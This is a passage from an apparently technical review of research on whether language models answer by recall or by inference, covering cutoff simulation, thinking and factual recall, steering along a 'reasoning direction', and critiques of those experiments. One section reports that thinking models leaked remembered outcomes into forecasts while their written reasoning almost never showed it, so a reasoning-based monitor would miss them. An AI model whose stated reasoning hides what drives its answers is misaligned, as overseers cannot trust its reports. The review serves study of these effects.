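| Think step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Restate the cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Restate the cutoff, then recall dated facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings facts from after the cutoff into the text, where they influence the answer. Restating the cutoff puts the constraint in the text instead. This would explain why the content of a short text mattered more than its length.

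Absolute success rates depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, and counting any changed answer as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in Asai and colleagues' test. Asai and colleagues had kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before the event. Restating the cutoff and recalling dated facts raised success from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that merely made the model say "no" more often would also have scored well.

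Forecasts are a stricter test, because a probability can lean toward a remembered outcome even if the model never mentions it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions were settled before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions had been settled. If the instruction worked, a model should do equally well on both groups.

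Each forecast received a Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 0.5 scores 0.25. Models did much better on the questions they could have read about, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get more coverage. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications in its reasoning.

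The later questions were probably not much harder, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide another check, because they came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended but after GPT-5.1's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two had similar scores on questions that neither could have read about.

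Most leaks were harder to spot than the NATO one. The three thinking models avoided any reference to later events in their written reasoning 98.8% of the time, but they had a larger remaining gap than the other six models (0.097 against 0.067). A sensor based only on the written reasoning would have classified nearly all of these forecasts as clean.

One result does look like a shift away from recall. Without the cutoff instruction, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models worse on questions whose outcomes they could have read about and better on the others. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models can use a remembered outcome immediately when they answer directly, and that writing out reasoning interferes with this. With the cutoff instruction, asking for steps changed little.

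### Thinking also improves recall

Questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" require no inference, so thinking should not help with them if it simply moves a model from recall to inference. Zhao and colleagues compared thinking on and off for 800 such questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and 824 questions from FRAMES, which require combining several facts. The models had no access to search.

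| Model | Single facts, off → on | Combined facts, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 50.4% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 8.3% → 17.0% |

For GPT-5, "off" means its minimal effort level. Thinking helped three of the four models more on combined facts than on single facts, as one would expect if it aids inference. But it also doubled GPT-5's score on single facts. Part of that gain could come from GPT-5 being more willing to answer, since the prompt told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. That can't explain all of the gain, because wrong answers also fell, from 24.5% to 14.9%. Of the questions it attempted, GPT-5 got about 45% right without thinking and about 74% right with it.

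In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer questions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and measured how often at least one of k answers was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain probably did not come from breaking questions into parts.

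Some of the gain from thinking came without any meaningful text. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, single-answer accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. Writing the filler sentence once helped less, so the gain depended on the number of tokens as well as on being in thinking mode. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, which can apparently help it find a stored fact. The benefit grew up to about 2,000 filler tokens on this benchmark and then declined.

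The content of the reasoning matters as well, especially over many attempts. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, but meaningless text of similar length did not.

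Listing facts can also mislead a model, because it may invent some of them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning texts whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions may explain part of this gap, since they could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared texts for the same question. Keeping only texts whose facts passed a web search would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Such filtering would form a closed loop, with a sensor that uses information from outside the model.

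Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts a model lacks from facts it stores but cannot produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. (Asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club reverses a sentence about where Oasis first played.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but did not know a quarter to a third of them without thinking. With thinking on, such models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

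The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counted as stored after one success in two tries but as known only after four in four. But the difference in thresholds does not explain why thinking helped so much more with stored facts than with missing ones, or why it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on facts from little-read pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

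More thinking beyond a modest amount rarely helped, since a model that has already retrieved what it stores can't retrieve more by thinking longer. Across 14 models, Zhao and colleagues found that larger budgets gave no consistent gain in factual accuracy, and o4-mini's accuracy stayed almost unchanged as its reasoning grew more than eightfold. Some models made more errors, including GPT-5 mini, whose share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower setting. It tended to guess early and then make up details to support the guess.

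Recall and inference can improve together, because both benefit from extra computation and from useful text in the context. These results therefore undermine the idea of a single scale on which more inference means less recall, although the two do compete in the pencil problem, where only one number can be the answer. A control loop that turns thinking on whenever it detects recall might improve the recall instead, which would be the wrong outcome in the rabbit puzzle.

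### A length set before thinking begins

Thinking models write more for harder problems, and the rough length of their reasoning seems to be set before they start. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on competition-style maths problems. The researchers recorded the activations at the token that opens the reasoning, when the model has read the question but written nothing. They trained a linear probe on these activations to predict the number of reasoning tokens, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual number in models of several sizes. Later layers gave better predictions.

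Sheng and colleagues averaged the activations for the problems at each of five difficulty levels, then subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 (1 means the same direction), and were longer for harder problems. The researchers then added a multiple of the four vectors' average to the activations, as in the steering formula. A negative multiple shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but the final answer kept its length. The vector works by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning.

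The researchers built the vector from easy and hard problems, so it may represent difficulty, with length as a consequence. The probe has the same ambiguity. The steering experiment shows that the direction affects length, whatever else it represents.

Making models think longer this way helped only a little: with a positive multiple, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The largest gain was from 61.3% to 67.1% on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Larger multiples brought no further gain and sometimes did harm. The probe may be more useful for a control loop, because it gives a reading before the model generates any thinking tokens. A loop could use it to shorten the reasoning on easy problems, a use that Sheng and colleagues demonstrate. But length is a poor measure of inference, since a long text can consist of recalled facts or of "Let me think."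 repeated.

### Running the middle layers again

A model can also do extra computation by reusing its layers instead of generating more tokens. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) passed each activation through a block of middle layers more than once, without changing any weights. Simple repetition made Gemma 2 2B worse at every position they tried, probably because the layers received activations unlike those in training. Averaging the repeated results with the original activation made the method stable, but the gains were small and did not clearly favour reasoning. With plain averaging, Gemma 2 2B rose from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K's word problems and from 53.9% to 54.5% on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Gemma 2 9B gained 0.1 and 0.3 points, and Llama 3 8B lost half a point on MMLU. All of these differences are smaller than the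 reported margins of error.

Repeating layers also adds computation to every token. Running 9 of a model's 36 layers twice means 45 layer passes instead of 36, or 1.25 times the computation. Sukthanker and Cameron did this with Qwen3-8B and no extra training. Its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the 8B model with repeated layers and scored significantly higher on MATH-500. Only their smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, gained enough from repetition to justify the extra computation, and it had been trained further to use the repeated layers, so its weights were no longer frozen.

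## A reasoning direction inside the model

Thinking budgets and repeated layers give a model more computation, which can improve recall as much as inference. To push a model specifically toward inference, a control loop needs something inside the model that differs between the two. Hong and colleagues propose the reasoning direction. They report that it works as a sensor, because an activation's position along it indicates what kind of question the model is facing, and as an actuator, because pushing activations along it improves the answers. Their evidence comes from four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and OLMo 2 7B.

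### The questions behind the direction

The direction is a difference between two averages, so its meaning depends on which questions go into each. Hong and colleagues drew on five public benchmarks. They put GSM8K and MGSM, a translation of GSM8K problems into ten languages, in the reasoning set. In the memory set they put PopQA, which asks for single facts about named people and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

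The fifth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, contains both kinds of question. It is a harder version of MMLU, with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields and ten options per question. GPT-4o gave each question a score between 0 (pure recall) and 1 (multi-step reasoning). Questions scoring above 0.5 went into the reasoning set and the rest into the memory set.

The scoring instructions define "reasoning" for this part of the data. GPT-4o had to add 0.5 if a question contains numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question that mentions a percentage and needs one calculation therefore scores 0.8. The bottom of the scale covers both factual recall and "the inference of humanities knowledge". One worked example is a legal question about whether a neighbour can recover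 damages from the owner of an apartment building. It gets 0.35, which puts it in the memory set, even though the accompanying note describes it as requiring multi-step reasoning.

These labels come closer to separating calculation from non-calculation than inference from recall. Applying a legal rule to the facts of a case takes inference, but it is labeled as memory. A physics problem that a model has seen many times is labeled as reasoning as long as it contains numbers.

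### From two averages to one vector

For each question, Hong and colleagues recorded the activation of the last token, at the point where the model is about to write its answer. They did this at every layer and computed one vector per layer:

r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over memory questions)

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a reasoning average of (3, 1) and a memory average of (1, 2). Then r = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The length of r is √5, about 2.24. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length one.

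To read an activation h, the experimenter computes its projection onto the direction, r̂·h. For a new question with h = (1, 1), r·h is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and dividing by the length of r, 2.24, gives a projection of about 0.45. The reasoning average has a projection of 2.24 and the memory average 0, so the new question looks more like a memory question.

Steering by addition uses the formula h' = h + αr. With α = 0.5, the activation becomes (1, 1) + (1, −0.5) = (2, 0.5). Ablation removes the component along r instead:

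h' = h − r̂(r̂·h) = (1, 1) − (1/5)(2, −1) = (0.6, 1.2)

| Operation | Activation | Projection onto r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.45 |
| Addition with α = 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 1.57 |
| Ablation | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 |

The addition moved the activation past 1.12, the halfway point between the two averages, so it is now classified as a reasoning question. Because r keeps its original length, α measures the shift as a fraction of the distance between the averages. Setting α to 1 would move the average memory activation to the average reasoning activation, and setting it to 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way. A negative α moves the activation toward memory.

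Ablation sets an activation's projection to 0, which means different things in different models. In the toy case, the average memory question projects to 0, so ablation gives any activation the projection of a typical memory question. If the averages for memory and reasoning questions were both far from 0, ablation would move activations to values the model rarely produces. Hong and colleagues define both ablation and addition, but the steering results they report come from addition.

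### What the direction reads

Hong and colleagues reduced the activations of a middle layer to their two main dimensions of variation and found that a straight line separated reasoning questions from memory questions in each of the four models. In these models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers trained further to follow requests, reasoning questions mostly fell on the positive side of the direction and memory questions on the negative side, most clearly in the middle layers.

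The projection also tended to rise with GPT-4o's scores. Across MMLU-Pro questions, the rank correlation was 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B. Some of this correlation is built in, because the same benchmark and scores helped define the direction. The scoring instructions are a bigger problem, because if numbers alone add 0.5 to a question's score, a direction that responded only to numbers and calculation would also correlate strongly with the scores.

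Hong and colleagues argue against such a superficial explanation by pointing out that one direction separates the sets across subjects, answer formats and languages. The direction therefore can't merely be detecting English or multiple-choice questions, but it could still be detecting arithmetic, since school maths problems contain numbers in any language.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of the separation simple features can reproduce. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. Nabi first compared competition maths problems with PopQA questions, but the maths problems were so much longer that length alone could identify them. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more benchmarks and balanced the lengths group by group, which gave 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions.

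The results below use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question length | 64.8% | 0.665 |
| Word counts | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Reasoning direction (layer 18) | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Probe using all 1,024 numbers | 99.8% | 1.000 |
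| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

The single direction did as well as a probe with access to the full activation, which supports the idea that one direction is enough to separate these questions. But a classifier that only counts words, giving more weight to rarer ones, came close without using a language model. The direction's AUROC was already about 0.992 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

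The direction could reflect the words of a question, the kind of work it requires, or both, and these question sets cannot distinguish these possibilities. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating the studied groups, not as a general axis of reasoning. A better test would include factual questions full of numbers, such as dates and populations, and reasoning questions without numbers, such as syllogisms.

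The pencil problem with 12 pencils and the version with 13 have almost the same words and require the same multiplication, so the direction would probably class both as reasoning questions. A control loop also has to detect whether the model is about to answer 36 or 39. Even a perfectly accurate sensor for question type cannot do this, because it detects what the question asks for, not how the model is answering it.

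### Pushing along the direction

In the steering experiments, Hong and colleagues added αr to every token of the question at one layer. They used the base versions of the four models, which continue text and have had no instruction tuning, so most prompts began with five or eight worked examples. The model could write up to 200 tokens in reply. α was positive for the reasoning benchmarks and negative for the memory benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

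| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning (α > 0)** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| **Memory (α < 0)** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
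| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in two. The large gains were mostly on MMLU-Pro, where the four models gained an average of 7.7 points on the reasoning part and 7.8 on the memory part. On GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the pencil problem, the average gain was 1.9 points, and Llama's 4.1 points account for more than half of the total. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The other models' gains of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8 points could easily be noise. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after steering would be more precise, but it requires counts of how many answers improved and how many got worse, which Hong and colleagues do not give for these benchmarks.

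Low starting scores also make the gains harder to interpret. OLMo 2 got 11.3% of the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions right, when guessing among ten options gives 10%. A base model can fail a question by running out of its 200 tokens or by never naming an option. Steering could therefore raise the score just by making answers shorter or tidier, and accuracy alone can't show whether it also changed how the model reaches them.

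### Who chose the sign and the strength

The experimenters used benchmark labels to choose which way to steer the model, toward reasoning for GSM8K questions and toward memory for PopQA questions. A deployed control loop would have no such labels and would sometimes steer the wrong way, so its gains would differ from those in the table.

Hong and colleagues chose the steering strength α by trying values in steps of 0.05 on validation questions, which are set aside for choosing settings, and then applied the best value to the test questions. This is sound practice if the two sets are separate. They write that they used the validation and test sets that came with each benchmark, but GSM8K comes with only a training set and a test set, so it is unclear which problems they used to tune α there. Tuning separately for different benchmarks also gives the method information that a loop facing mixed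 questions would lack.

These concerns would matter little if a random vector had failed to produce the same gains, but Hong and colleagues report no such control. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) ran one for a vector that makes Gemma 2 9B use more analogies. Adding random vectors of the same length at strengths from 0 to 2 left the output's score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. That result ties the effect to the analogy vector's direction. Without the same test for r, a gain on MMLU-Pro could come from the reasoning direction or from a general disturbance that happens to help base models with multiple-choice questions.

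### The GSM-Symbolic curves

An experiment that varied α continuously gives better evidence that the sign matters. Hong and colleagues tested the four models on GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic (which uses the same problem templates with new names and numbers), and the memory part of MMLU-Pro.

As α rose above 0, accuracy rose on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. As α fell below 0, accuracy dropped on GSM-Symbolic and dropped less on GSM8K, where it rose slightly at α = −0.05. Accuracy on the memory part of MMLU-Pro rose steadily as α decreased. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models may have seen GSM8K problems during training and answer some of them from memory. Steering toward memory would then do little harm on GSM8K but would lower accuracy on new versions of the problems, where the remembered answer is wrong.

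This is the pattern one would expect if steering shifted the model between recall and inference, and a general improvement would not easily explain the opposite effects on different benchmarks. The results on the two maths sets may differ for another reason. GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers make its arithmetic harder, and any harmful push may reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

Counting stale answers, like the 36 in the pencil problem, would distinguish the two explanations. The count should rise as α falls if the push brings back remembered answers, but not if it only damages arithmetic. If a positive α shifts the model toward inference, it should also narrow the gap between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, but Hong and colleagues claim only that both scores rise.

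The opposite effects could also arise if the direction mainly separates calculation from everything else. Pushing the model toward it would then help with word problems, and pushing away from it would help with questions about law or history. A loop could still use such a direction to choose between styles of answering, but this might do nothing for a maths problem that the model already treats as a calculation yet answers with a remembered number.

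### The 184 mismatched questions

Hong and colleagues also looked for MMLU-Pro questions on which the model seemed to be in the wrong mode, meaning that the GPT-4o label disagreed with the sign of the projection. For instance, a question labelled as memory might have an activation on the reasoning side. They kept the 184 such questions that Llama 3 8B answered incorrectly and pushed each activation to the side that matched its label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, or about 39 questions.

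Accuracy on this set could not have fallen, because the selection removed every question that the model had answered correctly. If the same push had also made 39 of the correct answers to the discarded questions wrong, overall accuracy would not have changed, but accuracy on the selected questions would still have risen from 0 to 21%. The result is better than random guessing among ten options, which would get about 18 of the 184 right. But a disturbed model often moves to its second choice, which is more likely to be right than a random option. A fair test would apply the push to all the mismatched questions, count changes in both directions and compare them with the changes that a random vector causes.

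Both examples that Hong and colleagues print are memory questions, so they steered the model toward memory in each. One asks for the speed of a sound wave through air when its frequency quadruples. The unsteered model reasoned that the wavelength shrinks to a quarter and wrongly concluded that the speed does too. After steering, it stated that speed in air does not depend on frequency. The other asks for the data speed of a 4G network, and the answer changed from 10 gigabits per second to a range of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit. Hong and colleagues think the 184 cases suggest that models make reasoning errors because they activate their general thinking abilities too weakly. The sound-wave example fits the opposite explanation better, since the model reasoned to a wrong answer when it could have recalled the right one.

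### Idioms, where both signs helped

Idioms provide a separate test of the method. A model must have stored an idiom's figurative meaning, but it needs context to decide whether a sentence uses the phrase figuratively or literally. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects and asked models to pick the right meaning from four options. In a memorization task, the model saw only the idiom. In a reasoning task, it also saw the idiom in use and an English definition. Three other tasks covered ordinary use and a dialogue version of the reasoning task.

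They computed reasoning directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B using the same difference of averages, once from their own idiom prompts and once from MMLU-Pro. They always set α to 0.1 for reasoning and −0.1 for memory. The table gives the average change in accuracy over all tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Source of the vector | Toward memory | Toward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Idioms | +0.44 | +0.36 |
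| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +0.40 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | Idioms | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | +0.78 | +0.41 |

Steering in either direction helped on average, and steering toward memory helped slightly more in all four comparisons. The same pattern appeared within single tasks. On the memorization task in languages with little training data, Llama's accuracy was 44.1% without steering, 45.6% when steered toward memory and 45.4% when steered toward reasoning. Almheiri and colleagues infer that memory and reasoning cannot be cleanly separated. They argue that the stored meanings of an idiom give the model candidates to choose from, so stronger recall helps it reason about the context.

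That may be true, but the choice of layers offers a simpler explanation. Almheiri and colleagues tried every second layer from the third onward (15 layers for Llama and 17 for Qwen) and reported the best one separately for each language, task, sign and vector source. If steering had no real effect and only changed accuracy at each layer by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 15 independent tries would show an average gain of about 0.9 points, and the worst an average loss of 0.9. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so chance would actually produce smaller figures. They found average gains of about half a point at the best layers and an average loss of 0.88 points at the worst, with one loss of 6.67 points. Chance alone could produce much of this pattern, including the gains for both signs.

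According to captions in their appendix, they chose the layers on a validation set, which would reduce this bias. But most of the languages have only about 100 idioms, so one changed answer moves the memorization score by about one point. Differences of 0.02 to 0.37 points between the two signs are too small to support a claim that memory steering works better.

Almheiri and colleagues also found that idiom vectors and MMLU-Pro vectors tended to work best at similar layers, most often the third, and they suggest that both use a shared component of the model. Many layers may instead have tied. The search started at the third layer, and many of the reported changes are exactly zero, so if the search kept the first of several equal results, it would return the third layer.

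Their measurements do offer a practical warning about α. Qwen's vectors were five to seven times as long as Llama's, so the same α of 0.1 added a much longer vector to Qwen's activations. A strength that suits one model can't simply carry over to another. (Too strong a push also damages fluency.)

### A claim to match R1

*Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong from a 2025 training course, applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. The post reports that, without additional training, steering at layer 6 raised accuracy above that of the instruction-tuned version and nearly matched "R1" at 23%.

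These numbers are less impressive than the title suggests. The comparison model is a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 1.5 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of the full R1, a thinking model with hundreds of billions. All the models scored poorly on the test, the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. The post's cost comparison names a Llama 3.2 model with 2 billion weights, but Meta released no such model, and the experiments used the 1-billion version. Layer 6 was the most effective of the layers the experimenter tried, which raises the same selection problem as in the idiom study.

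The post lists random vectors among the controls its author had not run and states that a similar gain from them would undermine the claim. It reports no tests outside MMLU-Pro. As a replication, it supports the separation of the two kinds of question in small models but adds little to the case for steering.

### A readable property that does not steer

Moving from reading to steering assumes that a direction which predicts a property will also change it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested this for a related property, whether a model's reasoning is on the right track. They trained a model of only 3 million weights from scratch on a number puzzle from the television show *Countdown*, in which the player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player can multiply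 10 by 50 to get 500, then subtract 75. The training examples included dead ends and the return to an earlier position.

In such a small, closed world, a program can check after every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact and don't depend on another model's judgement. The researchers also know everything in the training data.

Probes could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. Their AUROC was above chance early in the solution and reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then built steering vectors in three ways: from the weights of a probe, from a difference between average activations, and by gradient descent on the vector itself to make correct answers more likely. They tested the model on 256 new problems with and without steering, and counted both the wrong answers that became right and the right answers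 that became wrong. Those two counts are not available for the 184 mismatched questions.

No method helped consistently. The difference of averages corrected five answers and spoiled four. The vector fitted by gradient descent corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe vector, applied to all 22 attention heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at several points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did change the length of the solutions and how often the model went back to an earlier position.

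Given this result, a projection in the reading experiments that predicts the labels with a rank correlation of 0.840, or separates the groups perfectly, is no evidence that changing the projection will change the model's behaviour. But the tiny model, unlike Llama, learned only to search, so it had no stored answers for a vector to steer it away from. A vector might still shift a larger model from a remembered answer to a computation it can already do, even if no vector makes that computation more accurate.

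### When the weights change

A frozen model keeps its reasoning direction, but the direction may change when developers release a new version, often trained with reinforcement learning to reason better. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that others had trained on GSM8K problems by GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both versions separated the 400 questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine similarity between the old and new reasoning directions averaged only 0.453 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.17 around layer 15.

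The two directions are still related, because random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Adding the old vector to the new model would, on average, move an activation 45% as far along the new direction as a vector of the same length computed from the new model. The rest of the movement would be in other directions. Nabi did no steering, so the effect on answers is unknown. Nabi also studied only one small model and one trained version of it, and did not check whether unrelated directions had rotated as much.

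Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compute a reasoning direction once, from the starting weights, and keep it fixed during GRPO. They argue that GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model preserves the layout of the activations. They use the direction to reward varied answers on the reasoning side and to penalize answers on the memory side that stray from the reasoning-side ones. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B got 68.5% on 500 maths problems, compared with 64.6% for plain GRPO, and Qwen3-4B got 83.0%, compared with 77.4%. Nabi does not claim that the method fails, and a direction can be useful during training even if it no longer lines up at the end. Because the method changes the weights, the gains are not evidence about steering a frozen model.

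Evidence on whether directions for other properties still work after further training is mixed. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector computed from a base model's activations makes its reasoning-trained version backtrack more often, so at least one direction stays usable through such training. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* finds that a direction controlling cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, in an instruction-tuned model does not transfer cleanly to a sibling trained on a stronger model's reasoning text. So anyone who updates a model inside a control loop should recompute the direction and retune the layer and strength, even if the old direction still separates the questions.

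## Stored knowledge versus the text of the prompt

The reasoning direction comes from two kinds of question, so it can reflect any difference between maths problems and trivia questions. A narrower experiment keeps the question the same and puts a short passage containing a false answer before it. The model can answer from its weights or repeat the passage, and its written answer shows which it did. Steering shifts this choice by tens of percentage points in small open models, whereas the reasoning direction raised GSM8K scores by about two. But repeating a passage is not inference, so these larger effects are only indirect evidence about the pencil problem.

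### One false object in two sentences

Farahani and colleagues sampled 150 subjects for each of 27 relations, such as a place's continent or a company's owner. They paired the resulting facts with false objects, which gave 7,642 data points. For each pairing, GPT-5-mini wrote a relevant and an irrelevant sentence, each 12 to 16 words long and containing the false object. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence placed it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one described the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. Some false objects were the wrong kind of thing, as in a sentence that put the ridge in "the continent of Dublin".

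Both sentences mention the false object, but only the relevant one offers it as an answer. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the false object's tokens:

v = (average h, irrelevant sentence) − (average h, relevant sentence)

Adding αv at those tokens with a positive α should make later layers process a relevant sentence as if it were irrelevant, and so restore recall. A negative α should cause copying.

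The researchers tested both on PopQA and on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. They kept only questions for which the model could give either the true or the false answer, depending on the prompt. To test restored recall, they used an authoritative false claim, after which the unsteered models almost never gave the true answer. To test induced copying, they used a vague sentence that the models usually ignored, for example that official logs include an entry for Dublin. The table shows how often a steered model gave exactly the target answer on PopQA, at the best layer for each model.

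| Model | Recall restored (α = 30), question first | Recall restored, passage first | Copying induced (α = −3), question first | Copying induced, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 70% | 46% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 52% | 15% | 8% |

Steering strengths (α) of ±1 were too weak to change the answers. At ±100 the output became garbled, and its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model, rose enormously. The output often still overlapped heavily with the target answer, so an experimenter who tuned α on answers alone could choose a value at which the model no longer writes properly.

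### Why copying came more easily

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a tenth of the steering strength and barely raised perplexity. It worked whether they added the vector at the false object, the subject of the question or the final token. Steering toward recall brought back the stored answer only when they applied it to the false object's tokens, and perplexity rose sharply. At the subject or the final token, it only made the model copy less.

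They looked for an explanation in the attention and MLP layers, using PopQA questions whose subject and answers were single tokens. When they added the vector at the false object in Gemma2-2B, attention to that object fell in later layers and attention to the question's subject rose. The probability of the true answer then overtook that of the false one. They call this jamming. On their account, the passage sends a strong signal that the vector has to block at its source, before the final token has read it, and only then can the weaker stored answer emerge. Inducing copying is simpler because the vector only has to turn attention back to the passage, after which the MLP layers promote the word that attention found there. The evidence on MLP layers is thinner. When recall returned, their contribution to the true answer rose only slightly, and the increase was statistically weak. (A controller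 could also regulate attention to the prompt while the model writes.)

"Easier" refers to strength, position and fluency, not success rate. The best success rate was higher for restored recall than for copying in every model, on both question sets, and whether the question or the passage came first.

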